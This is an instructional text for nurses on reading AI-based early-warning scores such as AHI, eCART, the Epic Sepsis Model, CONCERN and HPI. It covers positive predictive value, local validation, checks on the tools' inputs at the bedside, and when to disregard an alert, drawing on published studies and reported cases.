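They also describe an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV test came back positive. The test caught almost every infection and had a specificity of 99.5%, but only about two in 10,000 women like her had HIV. Among 10,000 such donors, the test would give about two true positives and 50 false ones, so her chance of infection was about 4%. Some nurses find this case easier to accept than one about software, because they already think of HIV tests as good tests.

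AHI's manual includes a question that sounds like it is about the PPV: "How often does AHI indicate 'AHI Unstable' when the patient is actually stable?" The manual refers the reader to the specificity for the answer. A nurse can work out from this that 15% of stable windows show red, but not how often a red bar is wrong, which is 89% of the time on the first imaginary ward. A trainer can ask the class both questions and let the nurses find the difference.

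### Scores, alerts and patients

eCART's PPV of 8.9% is per score, so the trainer has to keep separate counts of flagged scores, alerts (notifications that reach someone) and flagged patients.

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, published both the first and the last of these for eCART. They calculated the score retrospectively for 362,926 stays in seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven system. At a threshold of 94, the tool flagged 52% of the individual scores that preceded deterioration within 24 hours. Counted by stay, it flagged 84% of the patients who deteriorated, because one high score at any time before the event was enough. It flagged 20% of all stays at some point, and about 19% of those patients went on to deteriorate. (Edelson holds equity in AgileMD, and she and Churpek have a patent on eCART that pays royalties.)

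An invented ward shows how much the apparent workload depends on the unit of measurement. Its 24 beds are full, and each patient stays four days and has 104 scores, the average per stay in AgileMD's prospective study.

- In a 12-hour shift the ward produces 312 scores. At AgileMD's rates for a threshold of 93, about 23 are flagged, and two of those precede deterioration.
- In a week the ward admits 42 patients. At the Yale rates, eight or nine of them have a flag at some point and one or two of those deteriorate, out of about two deteriorations in all.

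A nurse who is told "23 flags a shift" will expect a very different workload from one who is told "nine patients a week". The number of alerts depends on the hospital's notification rules, such as whether a second high score for the same patient triggers another alert, so the trainer should take the number from the alert log.

Before a log exists, a ward can roughly estimate its daily alerts by multiplying the expected number of deteriorations a day by the sensitivity and dividing by the PPV. Both rates have to use the same unit of counting. Romero-Brufau and colleagues assume two deteriorations a day per 100 inpatients, which gives about 16 alerts a day at a sensitivity of 85% and a PPV of 11%. In their experience, a ward can also have too few alerts, because staff then forget how to respond.

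AHI needs its own conversion because it gives an output every two minutes, or 360 in a 12-hour shift. If 15.1% of stable windows show red, a patient who is stable all shift would have about 54 red bars on average. The windows overlap, so one odd stretch of ECG can produce several false red bars in a row, and some patients probably have many while others have none. Fifth Eye analysed how the errors were distributed among patients, but the public summary doesn't give the result.

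### Two meanings of "precision"

"Precision" can mean PPV, the share of alerts that are true, or it can mean how narrow a confidence interval is, which indicates how much a figure might change if someone repeated the study with similar patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* uses the first meaning when it reports that a locally trained model's precision varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. Slides for nurses should avoid the word and use "PPV" for the first meaning and "how sure we are of this figure" for the second.

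Based on the confidence bounds, AHI's sensitivity could be as low as 88.9% and its false positive rate as high as 19.7%. If both were true, the PPV on the ward with 2% unstable windows would be about 8% instead of 11%. Fifth Eye calculated these bounds by resampling whole patients, which was the right choice because 150 windows from one patient provide much less information than 150 windows from 150 patients.

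eCART's intervals look far tighter. AgileMD gives the PPV at the high threshold as 14.2%, with an interval from 14.1% to 14.3%. The method behind it treats every score as a separate observation, though each stay supplied about a hundred related ones, so the true interval is probably wider. Even a correct interval allows only for chance in the hospitals studied. At the same threshold of 97, Edelson and colleagues found a PPV of 23.3% at Yale.

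The PPV was higher at Yale partly because specificity was higher, 98.4% against 97.3% in AgileMD's study, which removes a good share of the false flags. Prevalence can't explain the gap, because the Yale rates imply that about 1.1% of scores preceded deterioration, slightly less than in AgileMD's study, and a lower prevalence should lower the PPV. The method may also have contributed, since the Yale analysis drew one random score per stay, while AgileMD counted every score and so gave long stays more weight. The hospitals and their patients also differed. A trainer who has to quote a figure before the ward has its own could say "between one in seven and one in four at this threshold" and name both studies.

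### The Epic Sepsis Model, old and new

A sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of health-record software, is the best-known case of published accuracy figures failing to hold elsewhere. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of them with sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the Michigan figure as 0.63. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reported at the time that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

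Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. Both sets of figures could be right, but the Michigan definition was closer to what a nurse means by sepsis.

In a later evaluation cited by Yang and colleagues, an early version of the model had an AUROC of 0.62 when researchers used all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.47 when they left out predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from the actions of doctors and nurses who already suspected it.

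Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the first, so a trainer has to find out which one the ward has. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version outperformed the old one at all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, and its performance fell only slightly when the researchers counted only predictions made before staff recognised sepsis. To compare sites, they set each threshold to catch 60% of the encounters with sepsis.

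| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores to check per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

A score of 30 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. The study also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count result, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

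In the table, MetroHealth had less than half of Michigan's sepsis rate but a higher PPV, which shows that the AHI example can be read too simply. Prevalence determines PPV only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they often differ between hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported a similar pattern for the first version, which, across nine hospitals, did worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common.

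The same thing can happen between age groups in one health system. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals, without adjusting it to local data, and reported the results in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). But the model wrongly flagged almost a third of the older patients who didn't have sepsis, and fewer than one in 100 of the younger ones. The PPV was 13.7% in the older group and 22.9% in the younger, though the second figure is based on only 54 cases.

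Tuttle and colleagues also show that PPV depends heavily on the unit of counting. Over 31,951 hospitalizations, with an alert threshold of 25, the PPV was 14.5% per hospitalization, or six false alerts for each true one. Per prediction, it was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. For patients who develop sepsis, the per-hospitalization method uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis and ignores any earlier false alarms. Nurses receive those alarms too, so the per-prediction figure is closer to their experience, provided that every high score triggers a notification.

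Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours cut the number of alerts substantially, while the PPV stayed low. In the Tufts data, muting reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been true. This result comes from one health system and an unadjusted model, so it doesn't justify abandoning muting, but it is a reason to teach nurses that silence after an alert may mean only that the software is muted.

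### Measuring the ward's own error rates

A tool's figures can change between hospitals even when the software is identical. Yang and colleagues note that a model may depend on tests that staff order once they are suspicious, so a hospital that orders them later or less often gives the model less data. The mix of patients also matters. In AgileMD's retrospective data, eCART flagged 7.5% of all scores at the threshold of 93, but 16.6% of those from patients with COVID-19. The PPV was about the same in both, so a ward full of patients with COVID-19 would have had about twice as many alerts for the same number of scores, with a similar proportion of them false.

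Local validation means measuring the error rates on the hospital's own patients, ideally with the alerts hidden. Before looking at any data, the team writes down the outcome, the time horizon, the threshold and the unit of counting. Then it fills in all four cells of the table. Reviewing alerts gives the PPV but not the sensitivity, because the missed cases are among patients who had no alert. To find them, somebody has to list every death and transfer to intensive care and check whether an alert came first.

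Small samples are the usual obstacle. If 9 of a ward's first 100 alerts are true, the 95% confidence interval for the PPV runs from about 4% to 16%. With 90 true alerts out of 1,000, it runs from about 7% to 11%. Both intervals assume that the alerts are independent, but repeated alerts from one patient are not. Sensitivity takes longer to estimate because it depends on the number of deteriorations. The invented ward above has about two a week, so it would need about ten weeks to collect 20. If the tool flagged ten of those, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 27% to 73%. A hospital will usually have to pool data from similar wards or run the tool on a year of old records, and it should print the interval beside the result.

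The choice of figures matters as much as the sample, and the tool with the higher AUROC can be the less useful one. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two invented scores, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.88. At the thresholds they chose, the first catches 85% of deteriorations but produces 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, of which one in nine is true. The second catches 70% and produces six alerts a day per 100 patients, of which one in three is true. The researchers recommend reporting sensitivity together with either the PPV, the number of patients staff must evaluate to find one true case, or the rate of alerts.

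Figures collected after the alerts go live are harder to interpret because the alerts influence who goes to intensive care. An alert that prompts a transfer that would not otherwise have happened counts as a true positive. The hidden-alert period gives a hospital its cleanest figures, so it should come before the launch.

Until the local figures arrive, the class can work from AgileMD's numbers, as long as the trainer notes on the slide that they come from three other health systems. The trainer then redoes the 10,000-score table with the local figures and keeps the old one for comparison.

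## Checking the tool's inputs and measuring the patient directly

Error rates describe a tool's performance over thousands of scores, so a nurse can't tell from them whether one patient's score is right. She has to check whether the software had sound data and assess the patient's current condition.

To check a tool's inputs, a nurse needs to know which data it uses, how old they can be, how often it recalculates and what it does when a value is missing. She doesn't need to know how the model weighs its variables. Missing values are easy to overlook. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), a common score, adds up points for blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) gave a missing observation zero points when calculating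 MEWS, because nurses often do the same. A patient whose breathing rate nobody has counted then scores the same as one who is breathing normally. Other software may carry the last value forward or fill in an average, and the trainer should ask the vendor which method the tool uses.

### Gray, black and blank outputs

A black AHI bar marks missing data. The FDA summary at Innolitics lists the likely causes: the patient is off the monitor for transport or discharge, an electrode has poor contact, the patient is registered on two monitors, or the monitor or network has a fault. The nurse checks the electrodes and cable first, then the monitor assignment. A patient registered on two monitors may also have no bar.

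The gray bar is easier to misread because its label, "Noisy", suggests a loose electrode. AHI shows gray whenever the heart rate, its variability or the shape of the waveform falls outside the range that Fifth Eye validated. Movement can cause this, but so can a sudden rise in heart rate, so the nurse checks the patient and the rhythm before replacing the electrodes. According to the summary, gray windows were infrequent in the validation study and did not appear to hide unstable patients, but the FDA redacted the counts.

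The CONCERN early warning system, which scores patients from nurses' charting patterns, shows a gray icon until a patient has 12 hours of history (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*). New admissions, whom the staff know least, therefore have no score for their first half-day.

None of these outputs is a low score. At handover, "no AHI output since 14:10, electrodes replaced" is useful, and "AHI fine" is wrong.

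### Faults behind a normal-looking number

Bad data can also produce an ordinary score, with no sign of a problem on the screen. Rossetti, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data*, a preprint for software developers, describe how this happens with charting. A nurse finishes a task for one patient, but a second patient has a cardiac arrest a minute later, so the first patient's record stays empty for an hour or more and doesn't show why. In other cases, a nurse has to pick an option in a required field before she can continue, even if none of them fits the patient.

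The table sets out common faults and the check for each.

| Fault | What the nurse sees | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor ECG contact or movement | Gray or black bar, ragged trace | Look at the patient and rhythm; replace electrodes; take pulse and blood pressure by hand |
| Wrong patient linked to the monitor | Heart rate on the screen differs from the pulse at the wrist | Compare the wristband with the name on the monitor |
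| Faulty arterial line | Flattened trace, or a pressure that disagrees with the cuff | Level and zero the transducer, check the line, take a manual cuff pressure |
| Late charting | Latest observations are hours old; score steady although the patient looks worse | Take a full set now and chart it with the true time |
| Mistyped value | One reading far from its neighbours, such as a breathing rate of 61 after 16 | Repeat that measurement and correct the entry |
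| Old laboratory result | The sample predates the change in the patient | Ask for a repeat test |
| Treatment that masks a sign | Normal temperature after paracetamol; pulse of 85 on a beta-blocker | Check doses and times; examine breathing, skin, alertness and urine output |
| Proxy for something else | Score rises after an order or an extra set of observations | Examine the patient for the condition itself |

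A typing error can mislead staff again when it is corrected. Correcting the recorded breathing rate from 61 to 16 lowers the score, and a colleague who sees only the drop may think the patient has improved.

Treatment can mask a patient's decline even when every reading is accurate. Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation is 95% at noon on two litres of oxygen and still 95% at four o'clock on six litres. The patient is worse, but a tool that uses the saturation without the oxygen flow would miss the change. Rossetti, Lee and colleagues add that staff may chart saturations from before and after an increase in oxygen within the same hour. The nurse who increased the oxygen knows which is which and should say so at handover.

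A proxy is something software measures in place of what the nurse wants to know. AHI uses the ECG pattern as a proxy for blood pressure, which the nurse can quickly check with a manual reading. Some proxies are harder to spot because they come from the staff.

### Scores that rise because someone is worried

If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures, a sepsis score that uses orders as an input may go up a few minutes later because of the order. The order and the higher score then look like two independent opinions to the next nurse who opens the record.

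Yang and colleagues distinguish this from the usual technical error, in which a model gets information from the future, because the order was already in the record when the software calculated the score. But much of a score's accuracy can still come from staff activity, as with the early Epic Sepsis Model. They cite an analysis of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models using only administrative data and care-team activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, performed almost as well as published models that used the full record.

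The nurse should check whether the score rose before or after the culture order or the extra observations. If it rose afterwards, she should treat the rise as a sign that a colleague is worried, and find out why.

### CONCERN and its trial

CONCERN deliberately uses this kind of information. In the version described in the 2021 trial protocol, the software looks back over the past 12 hours and tracks how often nurses recorded vital signs and commented on them, which as-needed drugs they gave, which drugs they withheld, how often they wrote notes and what the notes contained. A green icon means low risk, yellow means increased risk without active signs of deterioration, and red means those signs are present. The developers set the thresholds so that 2–3% of patients would be red and 20–25% yellow. A full 30-bed ward would have six or seven yellow patients and usually no more than one red.

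Nurses often notice differences in a patient's colour or alertness before the vital signs change. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* notes that others rarely view nurses' documentation of these observations, although a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene. On past records, CONCERN performed about as well as MEWS and detected deterioration 42 hours earlier.

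The team then ran a trial that randomised whole wards, because clinicians move between patients. *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026) reports final numbers of 33,024 patients on 37 CONCERN wards and 27,869 on 37 usual-care wards, in four hospitals across two health systems. The trial excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care orders. Staff on the CONCERN wards saw the icon in their patient list and could click it to see the factors behind it. Under the protocol, nurses and doctors were to receive about 30 minutes of training.

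In-hospital mortality was 0.55% on the CONCERN wards and 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Rossetti reports a 35.6% lower risk of death. The raw percentages give a reduction of about 42%, so her figure presumably adjusts for differences between the wards. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that on the CONCERN wards the average stay was more than half a day shorter and the risk of sepsis 7.5% lower, but patients were about 25% more likely to go to intensive care.

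The protocol listed unanticipated transfers to intensive care among the outcomes the team hoped to reduce, so the increase in these transfers needs explaining. Rossetti's explanation is that patients were transferred early enough to benefit. In a further analysis of 54 patients whose score had risen in the 48 hours before an unanticipated transfer, each hour of delay was associated with 28% higher odds of death. That fits her explanation, but the group was small and transfer timing was not randomised. She is also a named inventor on a patent application for the technology.

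### Useful signal or echo

The trial is good evidence that CONCERN helped patients in those hospitals. It tested the display, the training and the score together, so it doesn't show whether the score detects something new or repeats a judgement the nurse has already made.

Wan, Rossetti and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that charting patterns add information. They used 63,285 intensive care admissions at 208 US hospitals to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. Patients who later deteriorated had an average of 37.5 heart rates recorded, compared with 24.7 for the others.

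| | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| MEWS | 24% | 12% |
| Frequency of nurses' observations | 23% | 19% |
| Both together | 28% | 26% |

So the number of observations carried information that their values did not. But the count may still reflect concern that staff already had, since an intensive care doctor may order hourly observations for a patient who seems to be getting worse. The results also may not apply to ordinary wards.

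Both readings can be right, depending on who sees the icon. A nurse who has checked a patient four times since midnight learns nothing about him from a yellow icon that reflects her four checks, but a doctor covering three other wards may learn a great deal from it. The icon can also reflect more than the nurse's own concern. According to UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, a worried relative, a care assistant or a medical student asking questions can each lead to the extra charting.

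Gleason, a nurse researcher, also points out that charting habits vary between units and nurses, and that staff on a busy shift may enter vital signs late. The icon may then be green only because nobody has had time to enter the latest vital signs.

A bedside check can also change the score. If a nurse responds to a yellow CONCERN icon by taking two extra sets of observations and the icon turns red, her own checking may have caused part of the change. She should look at the values she recorded. They are a better test of CONCERN than of eCART, because CONCERN, as the protocol describes it, uses how often vital signs are recorded, whereas eCART has usually already used the last set of values.

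### Does the Hypotension Prediction Index add to the arterial pressure?

The screen that shows the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) from Edwards Lifesciences also shows the direct measurement, mean arterial pressure (MAP). HPI predicts a MAP below 65 mmHg that lasts at least a minute. According to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, the index combines 23 features of the arterial waveform into a number from 0 to 100, gives 5 to 15 minutes' warning, and has a treatment threshold of 85. The FDA papers republished by Innolitics (2023) cover surgical and non-surgical patients with advanced monitoring. They describe the index as information "for reference only", which should never be the sole basis for treatment.

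Critics object to how the developers chose the training data. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* explains that the developers used knowledge of the outcome to select the input, so the model mostly learned that the current MAP is an important predictor. For instance, if the examples without hypotension come mainly from patients with a MAP well above the hypotensive range, a model can separate the groups by current MAP. In 100 surgical patients, HPI and the simultaneous MAP had a rank correlation of 0.99, so sorting the moments of an operation by HPI would give nearly the same order as sorting them by MAP.

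*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared HPI with ordinary blood pressure alarms in 91 patients. The researchers counted an alert as correct only if it stayed on until the pressure fell, and excluded alerts followed by a jump in pressure that suggested treatment.

| Alert | Average warning | PPV | Events missed |
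|---|---|---|---|
| HPI of 85 or more for 40 seconds (pop-up) | 2.6 minutes | 56% | 1.1% |
| HPI of 85 or more, at once | 2.4 minutes | 31% | 1.1% |
| MAP below 72 mmHg, at once | 2.2 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
| MAP below 75 mmHg, at once | 3.5 minutes | 20% | 3.0% |

Much of the pop-up's large advantage over a pressure alarm seems to come from its 40-second wait, which filters out brief dips, something any monitor could do. Without the wait, HPI did about as well as an alarm at 72 mmHg. When Rellum and colleagues gave the pressure alarms the same wait, the alarms' PPV improved and the differences in warning time and missed events disappeared.

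HPI's defenders first cite its accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology* calls it a pivotal step towards preventing low blood pressure and cites early validation studies with sensitivity and specificity above 80%. Critics suspect that those studies have similar selection problems. The defenders' better argument is that patients in most trials had less hypotension when staff used HPI.

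In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a trial with 99 patients, the median amount of hypotension (the average depth below 65 mmHg over the operation) was 0.16 mmHg with HPI-guided treatment and 0.50 mmHg with standard care. The HPI group also had more high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. An earlier pilot with 214 patients found no reduction in hypotension. One possible reason, reported in *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, is that anaesthetists often didn't follow the alerts, because the warning was short, the treatment algorithm was complex or they ignored the warning.

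Two more recent pilots also tested HPI-guided care. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy reduces duration* found that it reduced hypotension compared with standard care, while a treatment protocol without HPI did not differ significantly from standard care. This comes closest to testing what the index itself adds, but a significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the two groups differed. *Year in Review 2025* summarises the other pilot, in which Habicher and colleagues randomised 150 patients having lung surgery. HPI-guided care again reduced hypotension, but kidney injury followed in 5 of 75 patients with it and 3 of 71 without, too few events to show whether the rates differed.

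These trials tested HPI together with a treatment plan, so they don't show whether a plain pressure alarm with a 40-second wait and the same plan would work as well. Rellum and colleagues say prospective trials are still needed to find out. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the information HPI provides, but the trials suggest that an early prompt with a treatment plan can reduce hypotension.

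A nurse in recovery or intensive care should read HPI alongside the MAP and its trend. If HPI is 88 and the MAP is 70 and falling, the two agree, but both come from the same waveform. A blocked line or badly placed transducer can distort both, so a manual cuff reading is a more independent check.

### What a normal reading can rule out

A normal blood pressure, measured promptly, is good evidence against a red AHI bar. So is a pulse of 80, but the nurse should still measure the pressure because a patient can have a dangerously low pressure with a slow pulse. Cuff readings are known to be inaccurate at low pressures, and a false "normal" would do the most harm to patients whose pressure is low.

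eCART forecasts later deterioration, so a normal blood pressure now weakens the forecast only a little. At AgileMD's rates, about 142 of every 1,000 eCART scores of 97 or more precede deterioration. Suppose the nurse finds a normal blood pressure at 70% of those 142 scores and at 90% of the other 858 (invented figures). Of the 871 scores with a normal pressure, 99 would precede deterioration, so the normal reading lowers the risk from about 14% to about 11%. The real change may be smaller, because eCART probably already used a recent blood pressure.

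A forecast can still be wrong because of its inputs. If the mistyped breathing rate of 61 produced the score of 97, correcting the entry and recalculating the score removes the basis for the alert, which a normal blood pressure reading would not have done.

### A bedside sequence

The sequence below should take about five minutes, most of it spent on measuring. Each ward should time it with its own nurses and equipment.

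1. **Look at the patient and speak to him.** Note his breathing, colour and alertness. If he looks seriously ill, call for help at once and leave the software for later.
2. **Read the output properly.** Confirm the name, the time, and whether it concerns the present or a forecast. Gray, black or blank means no information. Make sure that no exclusion now applies.
3. **Check the inputs.** For a waveform tool, check the electrodes, the trace and any arterial line. For a record-based tool, look at the times of the last observations and blood tests, and for any value that doesn't fit.
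4. **Measure.** Take the pulse by hand, count the breathing for a full minute, and record blood pressure, saturation, temperature and level of consciousness. Use a manual cuff if the automatic reading is low, surprising or at odds with how the patient looks.
5. **Ask what could be hiding a sign or raising the score.** Look for recent oxygen changes, paracetamol, beta-blockers, fluids and drugs that support blood pressure, and for orders or extra observations that came before the alert.
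6. **Chart the new readings with the true time,** correct any wrong entry, and request a repeat blood test if an old result matters.

An invented case shows why a manual cuff reading is worth the extra minute. A man of 71 on a telemetry ward has three red AHI bars in a row. He says he is tired. His electrodes are sound and his pulse is 112. The automatic cuff gives 104/60, which would contradict the bars. But his hands are cold and he answers slowly, so the nurse repeats the reading by hand and gets 86/50. When she calls the doctor, she reports the pressure, the pulse and the cold hands first.

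## Deciding when to disregard the advice

After the bedside check, the nurse has to decide whether to follow the tool's advice. Hospitals tend to call any decision not to follow it an "override", but nurses make these decisions for different reasons and with different risks.

### Three decisions under one name

A nurse may reject the score because she has found that it is unreliable for this patient. She may accept that the score could be right but decline the action that the protocol attaches to it. Or she may call for help without an alert from the tool, when the score is low or missing. Strictly speaking, she is then not overriding any advice, but colleagues who read a low score as an all-clear may think she is.

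A nurse's next steps depend on how she departs from the tool's advice. If she rejects the score, she continues caring for the patient as if the tool were switched off. If she declines only the recommended action, the patient may still have the condition and need another treatment soon. If she acts without an alert, she has to explain her concern to someone who sees nothing on the screen.

Some doctors in training judge an alert separately from the advice that comes with it. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* surveyed 80 of them about a sepsis alert and its accompanying "advisor". A quarter found the advisor helpful but not the alert, and 6% found the alert helpful but not the advisor. If a hospital counts all overrides together, it can't tell whether staff distrust the score or the protocol is what they dislike.

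### The Hart case

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, he was still listening to the ambulance report when the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse, who supervises the shift, told him to follow the protocol by putting her in a room, taking her vital signs and starting intravenous fluids.

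When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician overheard the argument and stepped in.

Accounts differ on what the physician ordered. Scientific American reports that it was dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), written with the Associated Press, reports that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids and does not mention dopamine. Neither account gives the patient's final diagnosis or outcome, so a trainer can use the case to show how a disagreement unfolds, but not as proof that Hart saved her life.

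Hart refused to give the fluids but didn't need to dispute the sepsis alert, since a woman with blood pressure that low might well have had sepsis. The charge nurse treated the alert and the fluids as a single instruction, so objecting to the fluids seemed like defying the alert. The physician separated the two by treating the low blood pressure another way. A hospital spokesperson declined to discuss the case but told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams, a principle that is little help to a nurse whose supervisor has just told him to follow the protocol.

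Hart's refusal alone would have left the woman's dangerously low blood pressure untreated. She got treatment because a physician happened to be within earshot. A nurse who declines a recommended action should call a prescriber immediately.

### Was he right about the fluids?

For adults with septic shock or poor circulation from sepsis, SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, which is 1.8 litres for a 60 kg woman. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence as low and tells clinicians to consider the individual patient when choosing the volume.

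The best support for Hart's worry is *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease* (Jorda, Douglas and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed a trial that had randomised patients with sepsis and low blood pressure to restricted or liberal fluids. Among the patients on dialysis, 9 of 44 in the restricted group died before they could go home, against 21 of 45 in the liberal group. But the researchers chose this subgroup after the trial, and they describe the result as hypothesis-generating only. The patients with advanced kidney disease had also received about 1.8 litres on average before randomisation, so the trial is better evidence about the next litres than about the first ones, which Hart refused to give.

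By contrast, *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation* cites many studies in which patients with kidney or heart failure did no worse after the standard volume of fluid than patients without these conditions. In *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit*, Yaxley, Lesser and Campbell (2025) found no prospective study designed to answer the question and advise doctors to decide case by case.

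Hart's concern was reasonable, but nobody has proved it. It justified stopping to ask a prescriber, but it would not have justified a nurse deciding alone to give the woman no fluid. The rules for SEP-1, the measure US hospitals use to report their sepsis care, also leave the decision to prescribers. Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024) allows a physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant to order less than 30 mL/kg and document why, and it lists renal failure as one of the reasons. Official answers from Quality Reporting Center (2015) had already stated that the measure "is not a mandate for care". A hospital protocol that allows no exceptions is stricter than the national measure.

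Instructors who use the Scientific American account should warn nurses that its choice of dopamine is not the model answer, because the 2026 guidelines recommend norepinephrine over dopamine for septic shock, with high certainty.

### Grounds for disregarding advice

Hart's ground was that the action could harm this patient. The table sets it beside four others.

| Ground | Example | Limit | What the nurse still has to do |
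|---|---|---|---|
| Patient outside the criteria | An eCART score for a 16-year-old | The score is untested, but the patient may still be ill | Nothing more about the score if the fact is plain, such as age; ask a doctor if it is not |
| Faulty or misleading input | A saturation of 71% from a probe that had slipped off | The corrected score may still be high | Repeat the measurement, correct the entry and read the new score |
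| Contrary direct measurement | A red AHI bar, but a manual cuff reading of 128/76 and a pulse of 80 | Good evidence against an inference about now, weak against a forecast | Repeat the reading within minutes |
| Condition already known and treated | A sepsis alert two hours after the first antibiotic | The treatment may not be working | Check the trend and the plan; call the doctor if the patient is worse |
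| Attached action harmful to this patient | A large volume of fluid for a patient on dialysis | The score may be right | Call a prescriber at once for another order |

A nurse can disregard the score without another check only when the patient clearly belongs to a group the tool excludes, and this settles only whether to use the score. If the inputs are faulty or a measurement contradicts the score, the nurse should repeat the measurement, because the nurse's own reading can be wrong too. If the advised action would be harmful, the nurse always needs a second opinion from someone who can prescribe.

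An accurate input can still lead to a misleading prediction. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of the sepsis alerts in a children's intensive care unit at Mott Children's Hospital. A nurse who has just watched the treatment can explain the change in the vital signs, and can test that explanation by measuring them again once the child has settled.

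Another explanation for an alert is harder to trust when the condition behind it also raises the patient's risk. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a sepsis alert that Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, received for a patient with leukaemia. She was sure the algorithm had failed to take the leukaemia into account, but the hospital's rules required a physician's approval to override it. Leukaemia can cause an abnormal white cell count without infection, but it also weakens the defences against infection, so these patients get sepsis more easily than most. Whether or not Beebe was right, requiring a second opinion was sensible for that patient, provided a physician answered quickly.

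Nurses will probably disregard alerts most often because the team already knows about the sepsis. At Mott, many alerts arrived after the bedside staff had identified severe sepsis. In the trainee survey, 69% of the 67 who found the tools unhelpful complained that septic patients already had the right orders. But the nurse should check who on the team knows. If the day team suspected sepsis and the night doctor hasn't heard about it, the alert gives new information to the person who has to act on it. A score that rises from 94 to 98 after six hours of antibiotics is also new information, even to a team that made the diagnosis.

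*End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* records other reasons clinicians gave for dismissing alerts, such as not being on the patient's primary team or being busy with an urgent task. Neither reason is related to whether the patient has sepsis. Someone outside the team should pass the alert on, and someone busy with an emergency should hand it to a colleague.

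### The threshold rule

Even when a nurse has no reason to doubt a score, it may justify one action but not another. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* compares two decisions made under uncertainty. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

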